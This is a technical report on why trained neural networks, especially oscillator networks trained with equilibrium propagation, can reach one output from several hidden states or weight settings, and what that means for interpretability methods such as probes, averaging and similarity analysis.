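# Non-unique internal states in trained neural networks and what they mean for interpretability

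## Hidden units, stable states and three ways they can be non-unique

The inside of a trained neural network can be non-unique, meaning that several internal states, sets of weights or explanations may be compatible with the same outputs. This matters mostly for interpretability, the branch of AI research that looks inside networks to learn how they produce their outputs. A conclusion drawn from measuring one internal state may hold only for that run or that copy of the network, and not for other runs or copies with identical outputs.

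### Units, weights and training

An artificial neural network consists of units, each of which holds a number, and connections between units, each of which has a strength, its weight. The number that a unit takes on for a given input is its activation. In a feedforward network the units stand in layers. Each unit takes the activations of the layer below, multiplies them by the weights on its connections, adds up the products together with a constant (the bias) and passes the total through a nonlinear activation function. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers as they are and turns negative ones into zero. In the notation of artint.info's *Feedforward Neural Networks*, a chapter of an online textbook, the whole network is a nest of functions, one for each layer:

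f(x) = fₙ(… f₂(f₁(x)))

Input units take their values from the data, and the user reads the answer from the output units. The remaining units are hidden units, which the data do not set directly and the user does not read as part of the answer.

Training changes the weights until the outputs are right or nearly right. A loss function measures how far the outputs are from the targets in a collection of examples, and gradient descent moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. The examples give targets for the output units but not for the hidden units, so any use of the hidden units that produces the right outputs is acceptable.

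In a small example from artint.info, a network with two hidden ReLU units computes "if x then y else z", where x, y and z are each 0 or 1. One can choose the weights by hand so that h₁ is 1 when x and y are both 1, h₂ is 1 when x is 0 and z is 1, and the output is close to 1 when either hidden unit is on. This network comes within about 0.7% of the right answer. A network trained from random initial weights came within 1%, but it computes the answer differently. Its output is close to 1 by default, and h₁ lowers it. For the input x = 0, y = 0, z = 1, the hidden values are (0, 1) in the hand-built network and (0, 0) in the trained one, while both outputs are about 0.993. Other training runs can produce quite different weights.

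### Networks that settle

A feedforward network computes its hidden values in a single pass from input to output. Other networks have connections in both directions, so connected units influence each other and no layer can be computed first. Such a network starts from initial values and updates its units until their values stop changing.

The physicist John Hopfield described the best-known early example in 1982. He assigned an energy to every configuration of the units, using a formula from the physics of magnets, and let a unit change only if that lowered the energy. Davour (2024) retells Hopfield's comparison with a ball that rolls, with friction, through a landscape of peaks and valleys and stops in the nearest valley, in *They used physics to find patterns in information*, a background text to that year's Nobel Prize in Physics.

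Suppose the landscape has two valleys with a ridge between them. A ball released on either side of the ridge rolls to the bottom of the valley on that side. Each valley floor is a stable state, or stable equilibrium, which means the network returns to it after a small disturbance. The top of the ridge is an unstable equilibrium, because a ball could balance there but the slightest push would send it down one side. The starting positions that lead to a given valley floor make up its basin of attraction. Multistability means that a network has several stable states for the same input and weights.

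Hopfield wanted multistability, because each valley stored one remembered picture. For a network that has to give one answer to each input it is a more awkward property. Scellier and Bengio (2016), in *Equilibrium Propagation*, showed how to train networks of this kind on ordinary input-output tasks. They hold the input units at the values of the data point and let the state s, which comprises the hidden and output units, slide downhill on the energy E:

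ds/dt = −∂E/∂s

As the state moves, the energy changes at the rate −‖ds/dt‖², which is never positive, so the energy falls until the slope is zero and the motion stops. The prediction is the values of the output units at that point. The state is defined only by the condition that it lies at a local minimum of the energy, so one has to run the system to find it, whereas a feedforward network's state follows from an explicit formula. This condition doesn't guarantee a single solution, and Scellier and Bengio define the prediction as a member of the *set* of local minima.

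### One output, several hidden states

Write x for the input, h for the values of the hidden units and y for the values of the output units. With the weights held fixed, let S(x) be the set of all stable states (h, y) that the network has under input x. The central situation then has two parts:

- The output is constant on S(x): there is a function g such that y = g(x) for every (h, y) in S(x).
- The hidden units are not: for at least some inputs, S(x) contains two states (h, y) and (h′, y) with h ≠ h′.

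A toy system with one hidden and one output variable meets both conditions. Give it the energy

E(h, y) = ¼(h² − 1)² + ½(y − xh²)²

The first term has its minima at h = 1 and h = −1, and the second pulls y towards xh². The stable states are therefore (1, x) and (−1, x). Any start with positive h leads to the first and any start with negative h to the second, and the output is x either way. The hidden variable does affect the output, since holding it at ½ would make the output settle at x/4 instead of x, but its final sign depends only on its starting sign.

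If one runs such a system many times from random starting states, the output always ends at the same value, but the hidden unit's final value varies widely. Scatter here means the spread of a unit's final values over runs that share input and weights but start from different states. Wang, Wanjura and Marquardt (2024), in *Training Coupled Phase Oscillators as a Neuromorphic Platform using Equilibrium Propagation*, observed a settled output alongside a scattered hidden unit in a simulated network of oscillators. A system is path independent if it reaches the same final behaviour from every starting state. The toy system is path independent in its output but not in its hidden values.

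Training on outputs cannot penalise the scatter. The loss for one example has the form ℓ(y, t), where t is the target, and does not include h. Since every member of S(x) has the output g(x), every member has the same loss, ℓ(g(x), t), whatever its hidden values. Scellier and Bengio's training method nudges each output unit towards its target with a strength proportional to the remaining error, but applies no direct force to the hidden units. The nudge does spread backwards through the network, so while the output is still wrong, two stable states can lead to different weight changes. Once the output equals the target, the nudge is zero in every stable state, and the weights stop changing however many stable states remain.

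A designer could add a term to the loss that depends on h, such as a penalty on large activations. Such a penalty might favour one stable state over another in some networks, but not in the toy system, because 1 and −1 have the same magnitude.

### States, weights and explanations

Non-uniqueness can refer to three things. In multistability, one network with fixed weights and a fixed input has several stable states. Different sets of weights can also compute the same function, even if each network has only one hidden state for every input. Finally, different explanations can fit one network equally well, even if the researcher knows every weight and activation exactly. Each kind requires different evidence. Restarting a network from new initial values can reveal multistability, but it cannot show whether other weights would compute the same function or whether another explanation fits.

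An ordinary feedforward network cannot be multistable. With fixed weights, a fixed input x and no injected noise, the first hidden layer is f₁(x), the second is f₂(f₁(x)), and so on up to the output, so there is exactly one hidden state. Most language models are feedforward in this sense, because each layer computes its activations once for a given stretch of text. Their replies vary because the next token (a word or piece of a word) is drawn at random after the last layer has run. Only non-uniqueness of weights and of explanations applies to these models. Looped language models, which apply the same block of layers several times before producing each token, may be an exception.

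### Reordering and rescaling

The simplest way to change a network's weights without changing its function is to reorder the hidden units within a layer. If two units swap places and each keeps its incoming and outgoing connections, every sum in the next layer has the same terms in a different order. A layer of d units has d! such orderings, according to *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds*.

The 512 hidden units of a digit-reading network that artint.info uses as an example can be reordered, along with their weights, without changing the network's output. The number of possible orderings has more than 1,100 digits. So the label "unit 17" doesn't identify corresponding units in two copies of a network unless someone has first matched their units.

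Rescaling works for ReLU units because doubling the input of a ReLU doubles its output. Multiplying all of a unit's incoming weights and its bias by a positive number c, and dividing its outgoing weights by c, leaves the next layer's input unchanged but makes the unit's own activation c times as large. *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) points out that reordering is possible with any activation function, while rescaling fails for general ones such as the sigmoid or the hyperbolic tangent (tanh). Tanh units allow a sign flip instead, since tanh(−z) = −tanh(z).

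Networks that compute the same function can sometimes differ in ways that these changes don't cover. Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025) survey the proven results in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*. Under known conditions, two tanh networks that compute the same function have the same weights apart from reordering and sign flips. With ReLU, however, a single unit ReLU(ax + b) with a = 0 outputs zero for every x whether b is 0 or −1, and no reordering or rescaling turns one setting into the other.

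### Identifiability

Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if unlimited data would determine its value uniquely. Suppose a and b are unknown and we can observe only their product, ab = 6. Then a and b could be 2 and 3, 1 and 6, or −4 and −1.5. Measuring the product more precisely would not tell us which pair is correct, so the factors are not identifiable, although the product is.

The example is also a minimal neural network, with hidden unit h = ax, output y = bh and no activation function. Training on outputs can establish that y = 6x, but the hidden unit could still equal 2x, x or −4x. Determining which requires either observing the hidden unit itself or adding a further criterion. For instance, minimizing a² + b² leaves only a = b = √6 and a = b = −√6, so the hidden unit is identifiable up to its sign.

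Zhao and colleagues call a network's parameters identifiable up to a group of changes, such as reorderings, if any two settings that give the same function differ only by changes in that group. Identifiability in this broader sense means that the data and the stated criteria determine one answer, apart from named changes agreed to be harmless. Which changes count as harmless depends on the purpose. Rescaling a unit does no harm to someone who uses only the outputs, but it may mislead someone who compares activations.

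### Methods for reading hidden units

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) applies the same idea to explanations. Its title refers to a brain-scanning study in which a standard analysis found signs of social emotion in a dead fish. The paper defines an interpretability task by the questions an explanation must answer, the class of explanations allowed, and a measure of error. The task is identifiable if exactly one explanation in the class has the lowest error, up to symmetries accepted in advance. The paper argues that the most common tasks in the field don't meet this condition.

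A probe is a simple model, often a linear one, that researchers train to predict some quantity from the hidden units, such as whether a film review is favourable. A successful probe shows that the hidden units contain the information, but not that the network uses it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports that a probe for the sentiment of film reviews reached nontrivial accuracy on a copy of the language model BERT with random weights.

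Representational similarity analysis compares networks, or a network and a brain, by the pattern of similarities between their hidden responses to different inputs. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, collect these similarities in a matrix. For each pair of inputs, they multiply each hidden unit's two activations and add up the products. Reordering the units doesn't change the sum, but multiplying one unit's activation by c multiplies that unit's share by c². Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, built networks with more hidden units than the task required. These networks computed exactly the same function, but their similarity matrices were nearly uncorrelated.

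A sparse autoencoder rewrites hidden activations as sums of a few learned directions, called features. Researchers hope each feature will correspond to something a person can name, which single hidden units often do not.

Activation patching intervenes in the computation. The researcher runs the network on one input, replaces part of its hidden state with values from another run, and observes how the output changes. If the output moves towards that of the other run, the replaced part has some influence on the difference between the two runs' outputs.

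A circuit is a part of a network said to carry out a given behaviour. One common test disables everything outside the proposed circuit and checks whether the behaviour survives. Large networks often contain redundant pathways, a condition that *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls overdetermination. If either of two pathways can produce the behaviour alone, both pass the test, and the researcher needs another kind of intervention to find out what each contributes in the intact network.

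## Simulated oscillator networks: one answer, many hidden states

Wang and colleagues' simulation of coupled oscillators provides the most direct evidence that a trained network can produce the same output from many different hidden states. They wanted to know whether physical devices such as arrays of lasers could learn input-output tasks. Multistability interfered with training, so they examined it closely and found that it persisted in a network that had learned its task perfectly.

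### Coupled phase oscillators

An oscillator repeats the same cycle, and its phase is an angle that measures how far through the cycle it is. Lasers are oscillators, and so are many electrical circuits and vibrating membranes. Oscillators that influence each other can lock together, so that they all run at one frequency and the differences between their phases stay constant. Each phase then settles at a fixed angle relative to the common rhythm, and that angle can serve as the value of a unit in a neural network.

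Wang and colleagues give a network with phases φ₁, φ₂, … the energy

E = −½ Σᵢⱼ Wᵢⱼ cos(φᵢ − φⱼ) − Σᵢ bᵢ cos(φᵢ − ψᵢ)

The weight Wᵢⱼ couples units i and j equally in both directions. If it is positive, the energy is lowest when the two phases agree, and if it is negative, when they are opposite. The second sum plays the part of the biases in an ordinary network, since it pulls unit i towards the angle ψᵢ with strength bᵢ. Physicists call this energy the XY model. Every phase that is free to move slides downhill on it:

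dφᵢ/dt = −∂E/∂φᵢ = −Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ sin(φᵢ − φⱼ) − bᵢ sin(φᵢ − ψᵢ)

This is a version of the Kuramoto model, the standard description of oscillators that synchronize. Inputs and outputs are angles, and training adjusts W, b and ψ. All the oscillators have the same natural frequency, because large differences in frequency can leave the network with no stable state.

### Why random couplings produce many stable states

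In a simple example, three units are joined by equal negative weights, without biases, and the first is held at 0° as an input. Each pair has its lowest energy when the two phases are opposite, but three phases can't all be opposite to one another. The total energy is lowest when they are 120° apart, with the second and third units at either 120° and 240° or 240° and 120°. Both arrangements are stable and have the same energy, so which one the network reaches depends on the starting angles.

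A large network with random weights of both signs contains many such conflicts. It resembles a spin glass, a magnetic material in which some neighbouring atoms tend to align and others tend to point in opposite directions. Wang and colleagues cite a classic result on spin glasses that the number of equilibria grows exponentially with the number of units. Most of these equilibria are unstable, but even a small fraction of them can be a large number. The result applies to random weights, so it gives a reason to expect many stable states at the start of training but doesn't establish how many remain once training has changed the weights.

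The loss landscape, whose coordinates are the weights, can also have several valleys. In *The Phase Is the Gradient*, Rash Ahmadi (2026) trained the natural frequencies of small oscillator networks to tell two vowels apart. Only 46 of 100 random initializations ended above 60% test accuracy, but with better initial frequencies all 100 did. Rash Ahmadi attributes the failures to "multistability" of the loss landscape. Such failures are not evidence of how many hidden states a network has once its weights are fixed.

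### Equilibrium propagation

Equilibrium propagation, the method of Scellier and Bengio, compares two settled states. For oscillators, one training step goes as follows:

1. Hold the input units at the values of a training example and let all other units settle. This stage is the free phase ("phase" here means a stage of the procedure, not an angle), and its result is the free state.
2. Add a small extra energy βC that pulls the output units towards the target, and let the network settle again from the free state. This is the nudged phase, and it ends in the nudged state.
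3. Change each weight in proportion to the difference between the two states:

ΔWᵢⱼ = (η/β) [cos(φᵢ − φⱼ) in the nudged state − cos(φᵢ − φⱼ) in the free state]

The learning rate η sets the size of the step. If the nudge brings two phases closer, the weight between them increases, and the network will settle a little nearer to the nudged state next time. Each weight's change depends only on the two oscillators it connects, which is why the method appeals to hardware builders.

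For the cost C, Wang and colleagues first tried the distance D = Σ [1 − cos(φᵢ − τᵢ)], where τᵢ is the target angle of output unit i. Its slope is zero at both the target and the opposite angle, so training could stay for a long time near the opposite angle, where the error is largest. They replaced it with C = −Σ ln(1 + cos(φᵢ − τᵢ)), which becomes infinite at the opposite angle and quickly drives the output away from it. They still used D to report results.

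The comparison of two states gives the right weight change for a simple reason. Let θ be any trainable quantity, and let G(θ, β) be the total energy E + βC at the state where the network settles. At that state the total energy has zero slope with respect to every free phase, so small shifts of the phases don't affect G to first order. Therefore ∂G/∂β = C and ∂G/∂θ = ∂E/∂θ. Differentiating G first by β and then by θ gives the same result as the reverse order, so

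∂C/∂θ = ∂/∂β (∂E/∂θ)

At β = 0, the left side is the gradient that training needs. The right side is the change in ∂E/∂θ per unit of nudging, which can be estimated from the free and nudged states when β is small. For a weight, ∂E/∂Wᵢⱼ is −cos(φᵢ − φⱼ), which gives the rule in step 3.

The argument follows a single stable state as β changes. Scellier and Bengio show that a weak enough nudge leaves the network in the same energy valley. Contrastive Hebbian learning, an older related method, forces the outputs all the way to their targets. The network's states with and without this forcing can then be in different valleys, and when they are, learning usually deteriorates. Equilibrium propagation avoids that problem, but its gradient applies only to the valley where the network happened to settle.

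### Training all stable states together

With several stable states, a weight change that improves the output in one state may make it worse in another. It may even turn a stable state into an unstable one. Wang and colleagues therefore start the hidden and output units at new random angles for every training step, and they average the weight change over M_init random starts as well as over the M_data examples in the batch:

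δθ = −(η/β) · (1/M_data) Σᵢ (1/M_init) Σⱼ [∂E/∂θ at nudged state (i, j) − ∂E/∂θ at free state (i, j)]

Here i indexes the examples and j indexes the starts. Because the starting angles are uniformly random, each stable state counts in proportion to the size of its basin of attraction. A state that few starts reach has little influence on the weights, so its output may stay wrong for a long time during training.

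The idea comes from stochastic gradient descent, the usual way to train neural networks. Each step uses a random batch of examples, but the steps still lower the average loss. Different examples often require conflicting weight changes, but there is usually a workable compromise when a network has many weights. Wang and colleagues expected the same to hold for different stable states. They tested this numerically but did not prove it.

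### The XOR experiment

The main test was exclusive or (XOR), a function that is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. It is a traditional test because an ordinary network needs hidden units to compute it. The oscillator networks represent true as an angle of 90° and false as −90°, and every unit connects to every other.

Wang and colleagues trained networks of five units for 1,000 iterations, with one random start per input. The networks learned the task reliably, and the distance D almost always fell to zero over many training runs. But networks this small are rarely multistable, so this result does not show whether training can handle many stable states.

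They then trained a network of 30 units (two input, 27 hidden and one output) for 2,000 iterations and saved the weights at every iteration. After training, they ran the network with each saved set of weights from 100 random starts for each of the four inputs, and recorded where the units settled.

By the end of training, the output unit settled at the same angle from all 100 starts, so its angle depended only on the input and was constant on the previous section's set of stable states S(x). A hidden unit selected for display still settled at different angles from different starts.

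The display, however, covers only one training run and one of the 27 hidden units, so it doesn't show how many of the others scatter or whether they scatter together. It also doesn't establish that the selected unit affects the output. If the unit had no effect, its scatter would matter little to someone trying to explain how the network computes XOR. Nobody trained a probe on the hidden units or patched their values, so the effect of scatter on those methods still has to be worked out in a smaller network.

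The search could also have missed rare stable states. A state whose basin covers 1% of the starting angles has about a 37% chance of going unnoticed in 100 random starts (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). The true risk is lower here because the search was repeated for many nearly identical sets of weights late in training, but a rare state with a wrong output is still possible. In addition, the simulations ran for a fixed time, long enough for the network to come approximately to rest. A hidden unit with very weak couplings moves slowly, so its final angles might vary partly because it was still moving when the simulation ended.

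### Network size and the number of starts

For other measurements in the same study, Wang and colleagues used many more runs, training 100 networks of each size on XOR from different initial weights. Learning became faster as they added units, up to about eight, and slower beyond that. They attribute the speedup to the extra adjustable weights and the slowdown to the larger number of stable states that training has to correct.

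The effect of M_init supports this explanation. If a network had only one stable state for each input, every start would lead to the same free and nudged states, and averaging over more starts would change nothing. M_init made no obvious difference in five-unit networks, but in larger networks learning sped up as M_init rose, until the improvement levelled off. Different starts must therefore have led to different weight changes in the larger networks, which is indirect evidence of multistability over hundreds of training runs. However, the study measured learning speed over the first 300 iterations, so this evidence concerns networks that were still learning. The 30-unit run is the study's only direct demonstration of multistability after training.

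Extra starts also take time on a physical device, which has to settle again for each one. When Wang and colleagues divided learning speed by the number of starts, M_init, the result peaked at a fairly small M_init.

### Recognizing handwritten digits

XOR has only four possible inputs, so Wang and colleagues also tested oscillators on a more realistic task, classifying 8-by-8-pixel images of handwritten digits. They used 1,000 images for training and 700 for testing. The oscillator networks had 64 input units and ten output units, one for each digit. Some were all-to-all networks, and others had a single layer of hidden units. Wang and colleagues compared them with a linear classifier, which has no nonlinear hidden units, and an ordinary neural network with one hidden layer. The table gives each model's best test accuracy.

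| Parameters (layered / all-to-all) | Layered oscillators | All-to-all oscillators | Ordinary network | Linear classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,540 / 1,596 | 91.9% | 93.3% | 94.3% | 90.4% |
| 7,620 / 7,725 | 92.7% | 92.7% | 95.0% | 90.3% |
| 15,220 / 15,246 | 94.1% | 92.4% | 95.0% | 90.7% |
| 22,820 / 22,831 | 93.7% | 92.9% | 95.1% | 90.7% |

The oscillators are more accurate than the linear classifier at every size, so their nonlinearity helps, but they remain slightly less accurate than the ordinary network. One percentage point is only seven test images, so the smaller differences in the table mean little.

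In these runs, each image had one random start (M_init = 1), so averaging over the 300 images in a batch also averaged over starts. Wang and colleagues did not examine the hidden units of the digit networks for scatter. The accuracies show that the training method works on a harder task, but not that the trained networks have many hidden states.

Later work reached higher accuracies on MNIST, the standard set of 70,000 digit images, each 28 by 28 pixels. Rageau and Grollier (2025) obtained 97.77% with 500 hidden oscillators in *Training and synchronizing oscillator networks with Equilibrium Propagation*. They reinitialize the units for each image and run one free phase, without averaging over several starts.

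Rageau and Grollier also simulated oscillators with unequal natural frequencies, as real devices have. Some hidden oscillators then never lock to the rest. Their phases keep drifting relative to the common rhythm and act as background noise on the output units. Accuracy still stayed above 95% when the standard deviation of the natural frequencies was 10% to 15% of their mean. A hidden unit in such a network may therefore never settle on a final value, so its measured state depends on when it is measured, even though the network classifies most images correctly.

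### Responses averaged over stable states

An all-to-all network is hard to build because the number of connections grows with the square of the number of units. A lattice, in which each oscillator connects only to nearby ones, would be easier. In their 2024 study, Wang, Wanjura and Marquardt could not get a lattice with nearest-neighbour connections to learn the digits. They returned to the problem in *Dependence of Equilibrium Propagation Training Success on Network Architecture* (2026), where they needed a way to describe what hidden units do in a network that may have many stable states.

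Four kinds of 15-by-15 lattice were trained on XOR, with M_init = 5 and 100 sets of initial weights for each kind. Two kinds, including the simplest square lattice, hardly learned the task. The two that succeeded have skip connections, which link a unit to others beyond its immediate neighbours. Even these learned slowly, needing about 20,000 passes through the four examples, compared with 1,000 for an all-to-all network.

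To trace how information travels from input to output, Wang and colleagues flipped one of the two inputs and measured how far every unit moved. Because a unit may respond differently in different stable states, they averaged over the states:

rⱼ = ⟨ |Sⱼ(↓↓) − Sⱼ(↓↑)|² ⟩

Sⱼ is a vector of length 1 that points in the direction of unit j's phase, the small arrows stand for the two inputs, and the angle brackets denote the average over stable states. The measure is 0 if the unit's phase never changes and 4 if it always turns to the opposite angle.

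In lattices that had learned XOR, units in an affected region between the inputs and the output responded strongly when an input was flipped, and training had strengthened the weights there. Units in the surrounding marginal region barely responded. During the first 1,000 passes, responses far from the flipped input died away as random biases grew, but they returned later in training. In the most densely connected lattice, the total response peaked before narrowing to the affected region. The researchers picked the mapped lattices as typical cases, so the maps don't show how regularly the pattern occurs.

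This is a step towards interpretation because it identifies the part of the network that carries the input to the output, and it does not require a unique hidden state. However, rⱼ can be high even when the input has no influence on the unit. Suppose a unit settles at 0° or 180° with equal probability, whatever the input. If the runs being compared have unrelated starting states, half of the pairs differ by 180° and rⱼ is 2. Repeating the measurement with the same input in both runs of each pair would show how much of this value is scatter. Giving both runs the same starting state would also remove the scatter in this example.

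Lattice-like connections also work on full-size digit images. Wang and colleagues used a network with one hidden layer in which each unit connects to a 6-by-6 window of the image. It reached 96.05% accuracy on MNIST, compared with 92.3% for a linear classifier.

### Oscillators without an energy function

Everything so far depends on an energy that falls until the network stops. Gaspari, Avriller and colleagues (2026), in *Neuromorphic computing with optomechanical oscillators*, studied a system that has none. Its units are tiny vibrating membranes, each driven by an electromagnetic field in a cavity. In their simplified equations the phases obey

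dφᵢ/dt = Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ cos(φⱼ − φᵢ) + bᵢ sin(ψᵢ − φᵢ)

The coupling uses a cosine where the Kuramoto model uses a sine, so the network has no energy function. Suppose two units are coupled with the same weight W in both directions, and let K₁ and K₂ be the coupling's effect on each. If an energy E existed, with K₁ = −∂E/∂φ₁ and K₂ = −∂E/∂φ₂, then ∂K₁/∂φ₂ and ∂K₂/∂φ₁ would both equal −∂²E/∂φ₁∂φ₂. With the cosine, ∂K₁/∂φ₂ is −W sin(φ₂ − φ₁) and ∂K₂/∂φ₁ is +W sin(φ₂ − φ₁). These have opposite signs, so no such energy exists and equilibrium propagation doesn't apply. The phases also don't have to settle, and for some inputs outside the training data they were still changing when the simulation ended.

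Gaspari and colleagues instead simulated the network on a computer and calculated the gradient by differentiating through the whole simulation. Their network had two inputs, two hidden units and one output, and the task was again XOR. To make the solution tolerant of noise, they added slightly shifted copies of the four inputs, for a total of 20 examples.

They first tried averaging the weight change over random starts, as Wang, Wanjura and Marquardt had done in 2024, but no training run learned XOR. The cause is unclear, though they suspect the system's strong nonlinearity. Averaging over starts therefore doesn't always overcome multistability, even in a network with only three moving units. They then started all three units at angle zero in every run. Four of slightly more than 100 attempts with different initial parameters brought the cost below their threshold of 0.15, on a scale from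 0 to 2.

Gaspari and colleagues call the two best solutions A and B. Both compute XOR correctly from the starting angle used in training. To test other starting angles, they ran each network from 30 random starts per input and measured the spread of the output angle. They represented each final angle by an arrow of length 1, averaged the 30 arrows, and called the length of the average R. The spread is V = 1 − R. If all 30 runs end at the same angle, V is 0. If 27 runs end at 90° and three at −90°, the average arrow has length 24/30 = 0.8 and V is 0.2.

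V was zero for B throughout the regions around the four XOR inputs. For A, it was clearly above zero near (1, 0) and (0, 1), where the answer depended on the basin of attraction in which the network randomly started. Both networks had passed the test from the starting angle used in training, and the difference appeared only with random restarts.

The restarts measured only the output. B's output was path independent in these tests, but its two hidden units might still settle into different states from one restart to the next.

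### Training from one fixed starting state

Many schemes for training oscillators avoid the problem of different starting states by always using the same one. Gower (2025), in *How to Train an Oscillator Ising Machine using Equilibrium Propagation*, simulated a type of oscillator chip originally developed for optimization problems. Every free phase begins with all oscillators at 90°. With 500 hidden oscillators, the network reached about 97.2% on MNIST and 88.0% on Fashion-MNIST, a similar dataset of clothing images. Gower reports that random starting angles also work well, as long as they stay the same throughout. A related paper, *Learning at the Speed of Physics* (2025), also starts the free phase at a reference state and lets the network evolve to a stationary point before either nudge.

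Scellier and Bengio used a different shortcut in their original experiments to save computing time. They stored the hidden state the network reached for each training image and resumed from it the next time that image came up. The network therefore tends to settle in the same valley for a given image as long as that valley exists, and it may never reach the others during training.

The advantage of a fixed starting state is that, without noise, the network reaches one final state for each input. Every weight change is then based on a well-defined hidden state, and conflicts between stable states don't arise. If the network is always run from that start, its hidden values are also a function of the input, so a probe trained on them will receive the same values whenever an input is repeated.

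But then only the procedure makes the hidden state unique. Repeating a run from the same start gives the same result whether the network has one stable state or a thousand, so repeatability doesn't count as evidence against multiple stable states. The other stable states may give the same output, as in the 30-unit network of Wang and colleagues, or wrong outputs, as in solution A of Gaspari and colleagues. Accuracy from the usual start can be high in either case.

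Basin boundaries can also move when the input changes. The same starting state may therefore fall in different basins for two nearly identical images, and the resulting hidden states may differ sharply even though the output is the same. A researcher could mistake this for a response to a meaningful difference between the images.

Gower's tests with noise provide a partial check, because random disturbances during settling can push a network out of the basin in which it started. On a reduced set of 1,000 training and 100 test images, accuracy fell from 90.8% to 41.0% as the noise increased while the nudging strength stayed fixed. When Gower adjusted the nudging strength to each noise level, accuracy stayed high and reached 92.0% at moderate noise. Outputs that stay the same under noise are less likely to depend on one exact path. Establishing whether the hidden units have a single solution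 would still require restarting the trained network from other states and recording the hidden phases.

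## A small oscillator network solved by hand: how scatter affects probes, averages and patching

The effect of scatter on probes, averages and patching is easier to work out in a network small enough to solve by hand than in the 30-unit network of Wang and colleagues. The example network below was designed for this report rather than trained, and it only copies an angle from its input to its output.

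### The network and its two stable states

The network has an input phase x, two hidden phases h₁ and h₂, and an output phase o. Its energy has the same form as in the oscillator networks of the previous section, without biases:

E = −½[cos(h₁ − x) + cos(h₂ − x)] − ½[cos(o − h₁) + cos(o − h₂)] + cos(h₁ − h₂)

Each hidden unit is connected to both the input and the output with weight ½, which pulls the phases of the connected units together. The connection between the two hidden units has weight −1, which pushes their phases apart. The input and output are not directly connected.

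To find the stable states, draw each phase as an arrow of length 1, so that the cosine of the angle between two phases is the dot product of their arrows. Let v be the sum of the two hidden arrows and s the sum of the input and output arrows. Since |v|² = 2 + 2cos(h₁ − h₂), the energy becomes

E = ½|v|² − ½ s·v − 1 = ½|v − s/2|² − |s|²/8 − 1

The hidden units appear only in the term ½|v − s/2|². They can always bring it to zero, because two arrows of length 1 can add up to any arrow of length 0 to 2, and s/2 is never longer than 1. The length of s is 2|cos((o − x)/2)|, so once the hidden units have relaxed, the energy depends only on the output:

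E = −1 − ½cos²((o − x)/2)

The only minimum is at o = x, where E = −1.5. This is why the output always ends at the input angle.

With o = x, the hidden arrows must add up to the input arrow, which has length 1. Two arrows of length 1 do that only if they lie 60° to either side of it. There are two ways to arrange them:

- In the plus state, h₁ = x + 60° and h₂ = x − 60°.
- In the minus state, h₁ = x − 60° and h₂ = x + 60°.

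All forces also vanish at other points, where the hidden units have equal or opposite angles, but a small push from there is enough to start the energy falling. Swapping the two hidden units turns one stable state into the other without changing the energy, so the two basins of attraction are the same size and about half of all random starts end in each state. A researcher who watched only the output could not tell the two states apart.

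### Probes

Suppose a researcher collects runs in the plus state and fits a probe that predicts x from h₁. The probe learns to subtract 60° and makes no errors on these runs. In the minus state, h₁ is x − 60°, so the probe predicts x − 120° instead of x. If the researcher instead fits the probe to an even mixture of runs from the two states, the best constant to subtract is 0°, and the probe is wrong by 60° on every run.

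Giving the probe both hidden units makes a correct answer possible. Since the hidden arrows add up to the input arrow in both states,

cos x = cos h₁ + cos h₂ and sin x = sin h₁ + sin h₂

A linear probe that receives the cosines and sines of the hidden phases can therefore recover x exactly, but whether it does depends on its training data. If the data come only from the plus state, a probe can also recover x by turning the h₁ arrow back by 60°, turning the h₂ arrow forward by 60°, or averaging these two results. Since all of these probes fit perfectly, least-squares software commonly returns the one with the smallest weights, which here is the average of the two turned arrows. In the minus state, this average is off by 180°. If the training data include runs from both states, the sum of the arrows is the only linear probe that fits.

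High accuracy on new inputs would not reveal the problem if all the test runs had settled in the same state as the training runs, so the test set has to include restarts as well as new inputs. Recording each run's state also helps, because a sudden loss of accuracy can then be traced to a change of state. In the example, the sign of h₁ − x is enough to identify the state. In a larger network, a researcher could look for the states by grouping the final hidden states of many restarts.

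Neuroscientists face a similar problem when they record from neurons whose joint activity jumps between a few patterns, or states. Each state lasts only for a while because brain activity is noisier than a settled oscillator network. *Metastable dynamics of neural circuits and networks* (Brinkman, Yan and colleagues, 2022) reviews statistical models that infer the current state from the recording. In one example, from nine neurons in the taste area of a rat's brain, the researchers assign a short stretch of activity to a state only if that state's probability exceeds 0.8.

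### Averages over runs

Averaging a unit's values over repeated runs is a standard way to remove noise around a single true value, but here the values differ because the runs settle into different stable states. In an even mixture of plus and minus runs, the mean direction of both h₁ and h₂ is x. The network has a resting point at h₁ = h₂ = o = x, with energy −1, but it is unstable. Even the slightest difference between the hidden units grows until they are 120° apart, so no ordinary run ends in the state the average describes.

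If the mixture is uneven, the average also depends on how many runs reached each state. With seven runs out of ten in the plus state, the mean direction of h₁ is about x + 35°. Another ten runs of the same network might give a different mean.

A simulation can reach the unstable point if it starts both hidden units at the same angle and adds no noise. The forces on them are then always equal, so they never separate. This is a particular risk of the fixed starting states described in the previous section.

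Similar failures occur in physics and biology. Brinkman and colleagues describe a small magnet that stays magnetized up or down for long periods and occasionally flips. Its long-run average magnetization is zero, although it spends most of its time at one of two nonzero values. *Individual Variability, Statistics, and the Resilience of Nervous Systems* (Marder, 2023) describes a case involving parameters instead of states. Out of 2,000 model neurons, 164 fired one spike per burst, with quite different strengths of their electrical currents. A neuron built from the averages of those strengths fired three spikes per burst instead of one.

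Averaging within one run can be safe. The mean direction of h₁ and h₂ is x in both states, because their sum points in direction x. This requires averaging the arrows rather than their numerical angles. For x = 30° in the plus state, the hidden phases are 90° and 330°. Their ordinary average is 210°, which is opposite the correct direction of 30°.

### Similarity scores

A natural similarity measure for representational similarity analysis here is the cosine of the difference between a unit's phases in two runs, averaged over the two hidden units. If both runs are in the same state and their inputs differ by δ, both hidden phases also differ by δ, so the similarity is cos δ.

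If one run is in the plus state and the other in the minus state, the phase differences are δ + 120° and δ − 120°, and the similarity is

½[cos(δ + 120°) + cos(δ − 120°)] = −½cos δ

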